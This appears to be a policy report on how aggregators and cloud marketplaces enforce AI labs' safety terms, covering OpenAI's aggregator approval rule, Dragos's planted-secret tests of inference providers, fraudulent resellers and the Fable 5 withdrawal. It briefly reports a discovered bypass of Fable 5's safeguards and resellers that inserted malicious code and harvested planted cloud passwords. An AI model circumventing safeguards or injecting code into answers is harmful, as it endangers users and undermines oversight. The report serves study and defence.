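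The same policy update protects OpenAI's business. OpenAI forbids anyone to use its models or their outputs to prepare training material for a competing model. The ban covers scoring or filtering someone else's training data, but not research, software development or benchmarking. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real risk, but the ban also applies to rivals with excellent safeguards.

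A lab that wanted to copy OpenAI's models could spread its requests over many accounts at several aggregators. Approved aggregators would be well placed to notice this, and Huxiu suggests that OpenAI wants them to watch for it. Huxiu also points to lost sales. Some unofficial resellers use pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts to sell access at 5% to 30% of OpenAI's price. A crackdown on these resellers would increase OpenAI's revenue and make abuse easier to trace.

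OpenAI's approval decisions will be better evidence of its motives than the rule itself. Approving aggregators that investigate misuse, including those that promote rival models, while rejecting careless ones would support the safety explanation. Rejecting careful aggregators because they compete with OpenAI's own sales would support the commercial explanation.

### Who can afford approval

The rule may favour large aggregators whatever OpenAI intends, because some compliance costs are the same for aggregators of any size. Suppose the staff and software needed to comply cost $40,000 a month. The table compares this with the fees two hypothetical aggregators would lose if they stopped offering OpenAI's models. The last column assumes that the small aggregator's customers would then move all their spending elsewhere.

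| | Large aggregator | Small aggregator | Small aggregator whose customers leave entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monthly spending at stake** | $20 million | $400,000 | $1 million |
| **Fees at stake (5.5%)** | $1.1 million | $22,000 | $55,000 |
| **Cost of complying** | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Better choice** | Comply | Drop OpenAI's models | Comply |

A small aggregator might comply even though it loses money on OpenAI's models, because it needs them to attract customers. Others would drop the models or sell them without permission. Huxiu expects the approval process to protect established companies such as OpenRouter from new competitors.

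Huxiu's main example of an aggregator in trouble is b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. By early July it had more than two million users, who could log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu argues that this is incompatible with the new duties, so b.ai must either change completely or give up OpenAI's models. This slightly overstates the conflict, because b.ai could send OpenAI a hash of each blockchain account without knowing who owned it. The larger problem is that a banned user could create another account almost immediately.

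The rule makes it less risky for competing aggregators to be strict, because none of them can win customers for OpenAI's models by skipping a check that OpenAI requires of all of them. An aggregator could still win those customers by offering a similar model from a lab that doesn't require the check.

There is little evidence yet of how OpenAI is applying the rule. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on schedule but names no company that OpenAI has approved or refused. It also states that existing agreements still apply, so an aggregator whose contract already allows it to resell OpenAI's models may be in a stronger position than a new one. Three days after the rule took effect, Rašić was still describing OpenRouter as an easy way to switch between OpenAI's models and others.

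### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's new restrictions concern the customer instead of the aggregator. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), a policy that took effect on November 12 bars the use of Claude in regions that Anthropic doesn't support. It also bars companies from using Claude elsewhere if they have their headquarters or legal home in such a region, or if people or organisations there control them or own a majority stake. Anthropic described this as a clarification of its existing policy.

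An aggregator can't easily check who owns a customer. Suppose investors in an unsupported region own most of a company in Singapore. The company's requests come from Singapore, it pays with a Singaporean card, and its prompts are unlikely to show who owns it. If it spends $100 a month and checking its ownership documents costs $50, the aggregator needs more than nine months of fees on that spending to cover the check. Checking only large customers would make more sense, but a banned company could then split its spending among several small accounts.

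Once an aggregator identifies a banned company, it may lose little by enforcing the rule. Suppose the company spends $10,000 a month on Claude, then switches to another lab's model at half the price on the same aggregator. The aggregator's fees fall from $550 a month to $275. Anthropic loses $10,000 a month in revenue, minus what it would have cost to serve the requests.

Because customers can switch to other models in its catalogue, an aggregator is more likely to enforce a term that covers one lab's models than one that covers them all. Switching also means that the narrower term may not prevent much harm. Anthropic can use such a term to keep Claude from certain companies, but the term will stop those companies from using AI for some harmful purpose only if the other models are noticeably worse at it.

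### Catching thieves with planted keys

Aggregators have to trust inference providers much as labs have to trust aggregators. A provider can promise not to keep prompts, but neither the developer nor the aggregator can see what happens on the provider's machines. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested these promises by planting secrets in two million prompts.

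The secrets, known as canary tokens, included web links and passwords for Amazon's cloud. The passwords worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each secret appeared in only one prompt. If somebody used a secret, Dragos knew they had read that prompt and could look up the model, route and privacy setting involved.

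Dragos also traced where its requests went. It included in them the address of an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its location. It also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages, because each company along the route tends to wrap its own message around the one it receives. Of about 2,000 routes traced this way, several hundred included a system Dragos couldn't identify.

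The tests ran from July to November 2026 and found three kinds of leak.

| Who read the prompts | What Dragos saw | Did a no-storage setting help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers inside three hosting providers** | They tried the stolen passwords, in some cases within hours | Not always; attackers took some requests with the setting on |
| **Sellers on a marketplace for cheap model access** | They opened links and tried passwords by hand | Not against a seller who recorded prompts anyway |
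| **A Chinese lab** | Its systems opened links from over half the prompts sent to its models | No; they opened links from about two-thirds of prompts with such a setting |

In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen passwords came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were probably copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise to delete prompts after processing couldn't have prevented the theft. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers almost certainly took real customers' prompts as well.

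The Chinese lab's case is harder to interpret because security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous, so an opened link doesn't necessarily mean that anyone read the prompt. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so someone must have kept all of it.

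Dragos did not name the lab. On November 24 the Chinese lab MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had stored and opened links from some requests, including requests that customers had marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had deleted the links and turned the system off for the routes it had confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

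Planted secrets can catch a provider even if it leaks only a small share of what it receives. If thieves steal one request in 100 and try every password they find, 300 test prompts give a 95% chance of catching them. If they try only one password in ten, the same chance requires about 3,000 prompts. But a provider that stores every prompt and never uses the secrets would pass the test however many prompts Dragos sent.

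### How OpenRouter responded

Three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter removed three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, and told the customers who might be affected, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of the 125 endpoints belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. It found no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems.

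OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, and neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the same three where Dragos found attackers. OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together about incidents affecting their services, but the links don't show that it removed any of them. A developer who wants to avoid the removed providers on another aggregator therefore can't identify them.

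Rašić describes the zero-retention setting as "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", and blames providers for breaking their promises. That blame fits the providers that ignored the setting, but the three that attackers broke into may have meant to keep their promises. Rašić advises choosing specific providers and using only those, which would help in either case if the developer chose well. The developer would, however, give up some of the low prices and automatic retries that make an aggregator useful.

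OpenRouter could be strict with companies that host open-weight models because it has a lot of leverage over them. Sacra's *Hugging Face Channel and Threat* argues that when software sends each request to the cheapest or fastest host, customers deal mainly with the router and the hosts become interchangeable. If ten hosts share a model's requests equally and OpenRouter drops one, each of the others needs to handle only 11% more requests. OpenRouter loses almost no fees, while the dropped host loses all its OpenRouter business.

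The aggregator also had a strong reason to act, because the victims were its own customers. It would gain less trust by removing a host that protected prompts but let customers write malware.

Dropping a host may not be enough if other hosts secretly use it. Dragos found that prompts sent to some American companies also triggered the Chinese lab's link-opening software, because those companies were reselling access to the lab's models. It also caught one aggregator quietly sending some requests to the marketplace where sellers recorded prompts. A model with ten hosts may therefore have fewer than ten independent ones. OpenRouter is now checking where requests go after they leave its system and adapting Dragos's method for regular use. It will ask providers for evidence before restoring an endpoint's zero-retention status.

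### Resellers that sell something else

A provider can also deceive customers about which model it runs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 company-hosted endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Eleven endpoints failed. Hosts often compress models to save memory, so a failure isn't necessarily evidence of fraud. But a changed model may behave differently from the one the lab tested for safety.

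Unofficial resellers raise more serious doubts. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study that Huxiu summarises, compared labs' own services with resellers that claimed to offer the same models. It measured the models' performance and their behaviour on safety tests, and used fingerprint tests to check whether their answers had the patterns expected from the advertised model.

The largest gap in performance was 47.21%, which doesn't show how a typical reseller's model performed. The fingerprint tests failed to confirm the model's identity in 45.83% of cases, and the models' behaviour in safety tests was unpredictable. Huxiu blames the poor performance on resellers limiting computing time and filtering answers too heavily. If resellers substituted cheaper models, that would explain both the poor performance and the failed fingerprint tests.

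A reseller might substitute a cheaper model to make more money. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a million tokens and a reseller charges $3 for what it claims is the same model. The reseller would lose $7 per million tokens if it bought the real model from the lab. If it instead ran an open-weight model for 50 cents, it would make $2.50, and many customers wouldn't notice the difference on easy tasks.

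Some resellers attack their customers. *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid services bought through online shops and 400 free ones. According to Huxiu's summary, nine inserted malicious code into answers, and 17 tried to take cloud passwords that the researchers had planted. Malicious code is especially dangerous for AI agents, which may run it without a person reading it first.

OpenAI's approval rule could push some people towards services like these. A developer who won't accept an approved aggregator's checks can buy from a reseller that uses stolen accounts and was already breaking OpenAI's rules. The risk of fraud should discourage honest developers, who can usually go elsewhere. It may not deter someone planning a crime, who has more to lose from being identified than from getting a worse model. OpenAI would have to close the resellers' accounts as well as approve the legitimate aggregators.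 Publishing a list of approved aggregators would also help customers.

### Stripe and Hugging Face

Two deals in 2026 could make OpenRouter more powerful. Huxiu reported that Stripe agreed to buy it for about $7.5 billion, roughly 150 times its annualised May revenue of just over $50 million. If all that revenue came from the 5.5% fee, developers were spending about $75 million a month through OpenRouter, somewhat less than through the imaginary aggregator in the earlier examples.

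Stripe could make bans easier to enforce. OpenRouter gave Stripe's skill at managing fraud and abuse as one reason for the sale. A banned developer can get a new email address in a minute, but a new bank card takes longer, and Stripe may recognise the old one from other businesses. This won't help much against developers who pay in cryptocurrency.

Stripe also has to follow the card networks' rules. OpenRouter already depended on Stripe to handle card payments, but as its owner, Stripe would have more control over what OpenRouter sells. The experience of Civitai and the game stores suggests that payment companies will act quickly against sexual material that could embarrass them. They may pay less attention to less visible dangers, such as help with a cyberattack.

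OpenRouter promised not to compromise its equal treatment of models for "any model, any provider, or any parent company". The promise should reassure labs that compete with each other, but it could make safety decisions harder. If OpenRouter stopped offering a model because its safeguards were weak, the lab that made it could complain of unfair treatment. OpenRouter could answer that complaint more easily if it published a safety standard and applied it to every lab.

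On November 16 OpenRouter announced that it now powered inference on Hugging Face, which previously had its own routing system. If both services depend on OpenRouter's routing, a provider that OpenRouter removes could disappear from both, even for a developer who appears to be multi-homing because they have an account at each. OpenRouter's decisions would then affect more developers, and providers would have more to lose by breaking OpenRouter's rules. The arrangement may also put another company between the end user and the lab, making it more important to pass safety identifiers along correctly.

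### Who can refuse whom

These deals give OpenRouter more power over hosts than over the leading labs. It can replace one host of an open-weight model with another, but if Anthropic or OpenAI withdraws a closed model, the only other source may be a cloud company that needs the same lab's permission to sell it. The lab can be firm with OpenRouter because many customers would buy from it directly, though Huxiu argues that others would switch models.

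OpenRouter probably depends on the four leading US labs more than their share of its traffic suggests. Their closed models supplied only 23% of that traffic by July 2026, but traffic is measured in tokens, and OpenRouter earns a percentage of spending. If the labs' tokens cost ten times as much as the rest, roughly the difference that Demirer and colleagues found between comparable closed and open-weight models in 2025, that 23% of traffic would bring in about 75% of spending. The true share could be quite different, because prices vary widely and have changed since then.

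Labs would lose some of this leverage if developers moved more of their spending to open-weight models. They would also have less control over the models. A lab can withdraw a closed model from an aggregator that ignores its safety terms, but once it has released a model's weights, it can't stop every host from running them. It can sue a host for breaking the licence, but only if the licence contains a relevant term and the lab finds out about the breach.

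OpenRouter could still refuse to send requests to such a host, or require every host of a powerful model to screen prompts. But no lab would threaten to withdraw the model if it didn't, and developers who disliked the screening could go elsewhere. Pressure to take these steps would have to come from regulators, payment companies or customers who wanted stricter rules.

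## Applying the test to cloud marketplaces

Cloud companies usually know their customers better than aggregators do. A business that rents machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google has normally given a legal name and billing details, and may have signed a multi-year contract. It may also keep its website and databases on the same account, so it has a strong reason to avoid losing the account. But when a cloud sells another lab's model, the cloud and the lab share the job of enforcing safety terms, and how they divide it differs among the three largest clouds.

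### Who watches the customer

A company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has to follow two sets of rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has its own acceptable use policy, and AWS notes that each lab on Bedrock has one too. ConductAtlas quotes the clause in AWS's terms that classifies other labs' models as "Third-Party Content".

Microsoft sells some models in its Foundry catalogue itself, including OpenAI's, and reviews these against its own standards. Outside companies provide most of the others, including Claude, so Microsoft says that Claude customers accept Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic processes their data. Anthropic operates Claude even when it runs in Microsoft's data centres.

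Google makes customers accept a safety addendum before they can use models it calls "Advanced AI". According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, these include Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's newest GPT models. Google stores every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the lab that made the model may search them for abuse.

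| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed models: whose rules apply** | AWS's and the lab's | Anthropic's for Claude; Microsoft's for OpenAI models | Google's and the lab's |
| **Closed models: who looks for abuse** | AWS | Anthropic for Claude; Microsoft for OpenAI models | Google and, for Advanced AI, the lab |
| **Closed models: who keeps Fable 5 prompts** | AWS, for up to 30 days | Anthropic, for 30 days | Google, for up to 30 days, sharing them with Anthropic |
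| **Closed models: who can exempt a customer** | Anthropic for Claude | Anthropic for Claude; Microsoft for OpenAI models | The lab, for Advanced AI |
| **Closed models: who can cut a customer off** | AWS, sometimes at the lab's request | Microsoft, or Anthropic for Claude | Google |
| **Open-weight models run by the cloud** | AWS's rules and the model's licence; AWS looks for abuse | Microsoft looks for abuse of models it sells itself | Not on the Advanced AI list |
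| **Open-weight models on rented machines** | The customer runs the model | The customer runs the model | The customer runs the model |

Anthropic requires that people be able to review how customers use Fable 5. On Bedrock, AWS's staff do this and Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts, according to AWS's *Data retention*. On Foundry, Anthropic's staff do it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Anthropic's models on Foundry because flagged prompts can leave Microsoft's cloud. The same requirement can therefore lose one cloud more business than another.

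Splitting the work also makes some misuse harder to find. If an attacker sent half the steps of an attack through Bedrock and half through Google Cloud, AWS would see one half, while Google and Anthropic would see the other. Each half might look harmless, so the companies might miss the attack unless they shared data.

None of this monitoring covers a customer who rents machines and runs an open-weight model on them. Microsoft offers to put a model's weights on virtual machines that the customer manages. A customer who dislikes the terms on Claude can switch models without leaving the cloud, as with an aggregator, but here any misuse may move to a machine that nobody monitors.

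### Exemptions for large customers

Google's rules for its own models are more lenient for large customers. If its software flags a prompt to an ordinary Gemini model, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days and have its employees read them. By default, it exempts customers with a Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms. Google logs these customers' use of a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer limits on cybersecurity work, but it keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud environment and doesn't let its employees review them.

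For Advanced AI models from other labs, an exemption instead needs the lab's approval. Pressure from labs therefore seems to have made Google stricter with its rivals' models than with most of its own. The list has also grown since an August 2026 version of the rules, in which Google Cloud listed only Anthropic's models.

Microsoft says customers can apply to modify or turn off abuse monitoring on the models it sells itself only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. It sets stricter conditions for some advanced models. AWS considers requests for zero retention together with the lab, and for Claude it leaves the decision to Anthropic.

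Some companies have good reasons to be exempt from monitoring. A hospital may have a legal duty to protect patients' records, and a bank probably has security staff who watch its systems. But an exemption also makes an account more useful to a thief. If monitoring catches 90% of misuse on the accounts it covers, but 40% of all misuse comes from exempt accounts, it catches only 54% of the total. That share will fall further if criminals learn which companies are exempt and steal their keys.

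### Why customers stay

Clouds have more leverage over customers than aggregators do because switching clouds is expensive. A company may have to move its data, rewrite software and repeat its security checks. It may also have committed to spend a certain amount with its current cloud. Verdict reports that companies can count spending on Claude towards such commitments to Azure. If a company has committed to spend $10 million on Azure this year but expects to use only $9 million, buying $1 million of Claude through Azure costs it nothing extra. Buying the same service directly from Anthropic would cost another $1 million.

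This gives the customer a reason to stay with Azure, but not necessarily with Claude. The customer could spend the same $1 million on an OpenAI model or on machines to run an open-weight one. A cloud provider therefore has the most leverage when it applies a term to everything it sells.

A cloud can make some terms almost impossible to avoid. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, a customer has to change a setting to permit human review, and Bedrock blocks the request if retention is off. AWS therefore doesn't need to catch anyone breaking this rule, just as Apple didn't need to monitor apps to withhold a phone's advertising identifier. AWS still has to find customers who accept monitoring and then misuse the model.

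### Why clouds may still hesitate

The size of their customers' accounts also gives clouds a reason to be lenient in enforcing safety terms. Suppose a bank spends $100,000 a month on a lab's model and $5 million on other cloud services. If the cloud keeps 20% of the model spending and 30% of the rest, it earns $20,000 a month from the model and $1.5 million from the other services. If enforcing a safety term creates a 2% chance that the bank will move its whole account elsewhere, the cloud's expected loss is $30,400 a month, which is more than it earns from the model.

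Google can respond to serious or repeated abuse by ending a customer's access to its AI platform or to all of Google Cloud. Most companies would fear losing their whole account, but if the customer is a hospital, closing it could stop the hospital's computers from working. So for most violations, a threat to cut off one model or one employee is more believable.

Cloud providers have also used privacy to win business. InfoQ (2026) describes customers who chose Bedrock because their data stayed within AWS. Monitoring breaks that promise if prompts are sent to the lab, and customers may still worry if AWS employees read the prompts.

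Investing in a lab can make a cloud provider reluctant to upset it. Amazon has put about $13 billion into Anthropic, which has in return committed to spend $100 billion on AWS, according to the Miami Herald. If Amazon refused to sell an unsafe Anthropic model, it could reduce the value of its investment. It would also risk losing customers to Microsoft and Google, which sell Anthropic's models too. AWS security chief Amy Herzog writes in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that customers want new models as soon as possible after release.

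### Fable 5 on the clouds

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted organisations.

Most of these safeguards worked both on the clouds and on Anthropic's own service. AWS said in its launch announcement for Bedrock that if a filter caught a harmful prompt, an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Mythos 5 was available only as a limited preview. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30-day retention on every platform, so customers couldn't avoid it by changing clouds. At first, Bedrock customers had to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic.

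The retention rule caused trouble even at Microsoft, which was selling Fable 5. The day after the release, the company was limiting its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, the government ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving either model to any foreign national, even one living in the United States. Anthropic took both models offline that evening and asked AWS to revoke access for all its customers.

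Amazon had reported a flaw in a product that it sold and whose maker it partly owned, so its financial interests evidently didn't keep it quiet. But the report was about a supplier, which makes it weaker evidence that Amazon would act against a large customer. Amazon also may not have expected the government to respond so strongly, since Jassy had raised concerns about other labs' models too.

Cloud customer records were not enough to keep the models available to Americans. AWS may know which company pays for an account but not the nationality of every employee who uses it, so it may be unable to enforce a rule about those employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

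The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored its own service the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. AWS's security testers helped improve the safeguards before the model returned to Bedrock. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the benefit of withdrawing Fable 5 was probably small. Still, the lab and the clouds showed that they could withdraw a closed model within hours and return it with a better filter, which a hub can't do with models that people have downloaded.

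### How customers changed the retention rule

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule to catch attacks spread over many conversations and accounts. In June it acknowledged that the rule had "real costs for us with customers". Companies in regulated industries found the rule especially hard to accept.

By September AWS had taken over human review on Bedrock. Anthropic had also announced a system that stores prompts in the customer's own cloud account, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse over time and warns the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

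Competition probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop the retention rule. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) also links the decision to objections from businesses. The rule had applied on every cloud, but customers could still threaten to use another lab's model.

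The new system should work well against a thief who steals a bank's key, because the bank will want to stop the thief. It is weaker if a customer's own managers are misusing the model, because they may receive the warning. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible customers, but doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning.

Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready, and AWS offered this for their internal use until December 31, 2026. During this period, Anthropic could still filter individual requests but couldn't search stored prompts for longer patterns. By November 23, enterprise customers could keep the prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

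### Cutting off Parler and an Israeli military unit

Cloud providers have occasionally refused service to well-known customers. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and concluded that the company couldn't moderate its site effectively. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order AWS to restore service. The site was offline for about a month before returning with another host.

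In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an intelligence unit within a much larger customer, the Israeli military. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit used Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

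Microsoft had found no evidence of misuse in an earlier review, so its account records weren't enough to detect it until journalists told the company what to look for. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article and planned to use AWS, so Microsoft probably couldn't stop the surveillance by ending its service.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 was different because it applied to a model instead of a customer, and AWS acted at Anthropic's request. No other cloud could keep selling the model without Anthropic's permission, whereas a customer that loses access to storage or ordinary computing can usually find another supplier.

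### What happened to Kiwi Farms

The clearest measurements of what happens after providers refuse service concern Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people and publish their private information. In *No Easy Way Out* (2024), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson studied a campaign against the forum in late 2022. They combined the forum's posts with data on web traffic, Telegram activity and public interest in the campaign.

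In September 2022 Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic meant to knock them offline, stopped serving the forum Kiwi Farms. A Russian company that offered similar protection took over but dropped the forum within days. Other providers withdrew too. Kiwi Farms repeatedly went offline over several weeks while its operator looked for replacements. Some activity moved to Telegram, and visitors used web addresses the forum had previously abandoned.

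The campaign then lost momentum, and Kiwi Farms returned to its main address. Traffic, active users, new threads and posts all settled at about half their earlier levels.

| | After providers withdrew |
|---|---|
| **Traffic to the forum** | Down by about half |
| **Posts, threads and active users** | Down by about half |
| **Casual users** | About 87% left |
| **Core members** | About half stayed |

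Halving a harassment forum's activity is a substantial effect, but it doesn't mean harassment fell by half. Some of the lost activity may have continued on Telegram, and the publicity attracted newcomers whose posts became more toxic during their first few weeks. The most committed members were also much more likely to stay than casual users.

Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders against one provider after another would work much better unless the authorities could also stop the people who run Kiwi Farms. The forum could stay online as long as enough providers were willing to serve it. Similarly, a criminal who loses access to one cloud needs only one other company willing to rent them machines to run an open-weight model.

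The comparison with AI has limits. Forum members may return because they want to talk to each other, while someone using AI to write malware doesn't need a community, so they may find it easier to move elsewhere. But casual misusers, such as people who try a harmful prompt out of curiosity, may give up, as most casual users of Kiwi Farms did.

### Clouds as regulators' intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies to help regulate powerful AI. The companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records of important customers, verify what those customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules.

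They argue that a cloud provider can learn a lot without reading a customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the total computing used. Patterns in how the machines work together can also help it tell whether the customer is training a large model or running an existing one.

For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them at 40% of capacity. Together, the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold in about 58 days. The cloud provider could calculate this mostly from billing data it already collects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but governments could use the same method in other laws, alongside rules on identifying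 customers.

The method is much better at finding a large training project than at finding misuse of an existing model. A few prompts about a cyberattack use little computing power and look like any other small job on a bill. To catch them, the cloud provider would have to read the prompts or rely on the lab's filters. A customer could also split a training project between two clouds, though this would make the work slower and harder. Heim and colleagues therefore want governments to coordinate their rules internationally.

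Even limited reporting raises privacy concerns. A sudden increase in the chips a company rents could reveal its plans to competitors, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all make AI models of their own. A verification team would need to withhold its findings from the employees who develop or sell those models. If the government also required clouds to inspect prompts, it could gain access to medical records, legal advice and journalists' research.

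Governments could also use clouds to punish companies they dislike. Before the Fable 5 order, the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the lab refused to allow all lawful military uses, seeking to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice before imposing the export controls. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

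The government may have had a genuine security concern in June, but customers lost access before they or outside experts could judge the evidence. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. Clouds would need similar protection if governments required them to enforce AI rules. Otherwise, a cloud that received an unjustified order would have little reason to risk its own government contracts by defending a customer.

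## Writing safety terms that intermediaries will enforce, and checking that they do

Most safety terms are harder to enforce than the retention rule for Fable 5, which Bedrock applies automatically. Somebody has to notice a violation, have a reason to act on it, and make it hard for the customer to do the same thing elsewhere. A lab or regulator writing such a term can take these steps in order:

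1. Name the harm, and an act linked to it that somebody can observe.
2. Give the duty to the company that can see the act.
3. Make ignoring the term more expensive than enforcing it.
4. Close the easiest route to a laxer service.
5. Tell customers why they have lost access, and let them appeal.
6. Test whether the intermediary complies.
7. Publish the results.

The order matters because a large penalty is of little use if nobody can tell when an intermediary has earned it.

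### Choosing an act that somebody can see

A term such as "use responsibly" is too vague to enforce. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same prompt about a computer virus was responsible, so an intermediary could defend almost any decision. "No prompts retained" is much easier to check. An auditor can inspect storage settings, search the logs and ask which employees have access, and outsiders can plant secrets in test prompts, as Dragos did. Even so, proving that a provider broke this term is easier than proving that it complied.

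A precise term can still be hard to check. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compares the rules of 30 labs. AI21 Labs did not allow customers to post its models' text automatically where more than 100 people might see it, but an intermediary can't see whether a person approved each post. The Technology Innovation Institute's ban on companies offering its Falcon 180B model through an API is easier to check, because anyone can look for a company that sells it.

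| Term | What someone could check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Use responsibly** | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| **No prompts retained** | Storage settings, logs and planted secrets | An auditor, and to some extent outside testers |
| **No automatic posting to more than 100 people** | Whether a person approved each post | Mostly the developer |
| **No offering the model through an API** | Whether a company sells access | Anyone |

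The EU's new ban on nudification systems shows that even a carefully written rule can depend on something hard to observe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines the images it covers in detail, down to which parts of the body count as intimate. But an image is illegal only if the person shown did not explicitly consent, and a website can't tell that from a photograph. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the largest nudification sites mainly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had the person's consent.

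A better term would require the site to keep a record of consent from the person in the picture. An inspector could then ask for the record, much as a bank can ask an adult site for the age and identity records that Mastercard requires. The regulation's introduction includes a similar expectation that systems intended for intimate images will reliably collect and demonstrate consent.

Which act a term requires also affects how much business is at risk. An identity check for everyone affects all of an aggregator's customers, while a check only for those who want a model with fewer limits on cyberattacks affects far less spending. The narrower check therefore reduces A in the enforcement condition.

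### Giving the duty to the right company

Lawyers often argue that responsibility for a harm should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, that people often disagree about who this is. If a patient relies on false medical advice from an AI product, the lab could have trained the model to be more cautious, the developer could have added warnings, and the patient could have checked the answer.

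Contracts should assign each safety task to one named company, based on what that company can see. If three companies share a vague duty, each may assume that another is doing the work. For the writing assistant that runs on Claude, the developer should supply a code for each customer, and OpenRouter should pass that code on and block plainly illegal prompts. Anthropic can look for patterns across many conversations, at least where it has permission to store them.

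Curl and Rozenshtein suggest an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images. The law could let a victim recover all the damages from any company in the chain. This would give each company a reason to check the others, but it could also lead a small hub to remove every image generator it hosts.

### Ways to make enforcement worthwhile

The tools below change different parts of the enforcement condition, λD + fT > fρA + k, where λD is the harm the intermediary avoids, fT is the fees it gains through trust, fρA is the fees it loses when customers leave, and k is the cost of enforcement.

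| Tool | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract penalty** | A fine raises λ; a threat to withdraw a model raises T | A lab that needs the sales may not act |
| **Liability** | Raises λ | It may lead to over-removal, and a small company may be unable to pay |
| **Conditional safe harbour** | Increases the liability that enforcement avoids | Checks can become a formality |
| **Certification** | Raises T | Customers have to notice and care |
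| **Shared ban list** | Lowers k, and lowers ρ if rivals use it too | One company's mistake spreads to the others |
| **Common minimum standard** | Lowers ρ | It may be weak, or break antitrust law |
| **Public law** | Raises λ and lowers ρ | It needs an authority that will enforce it |

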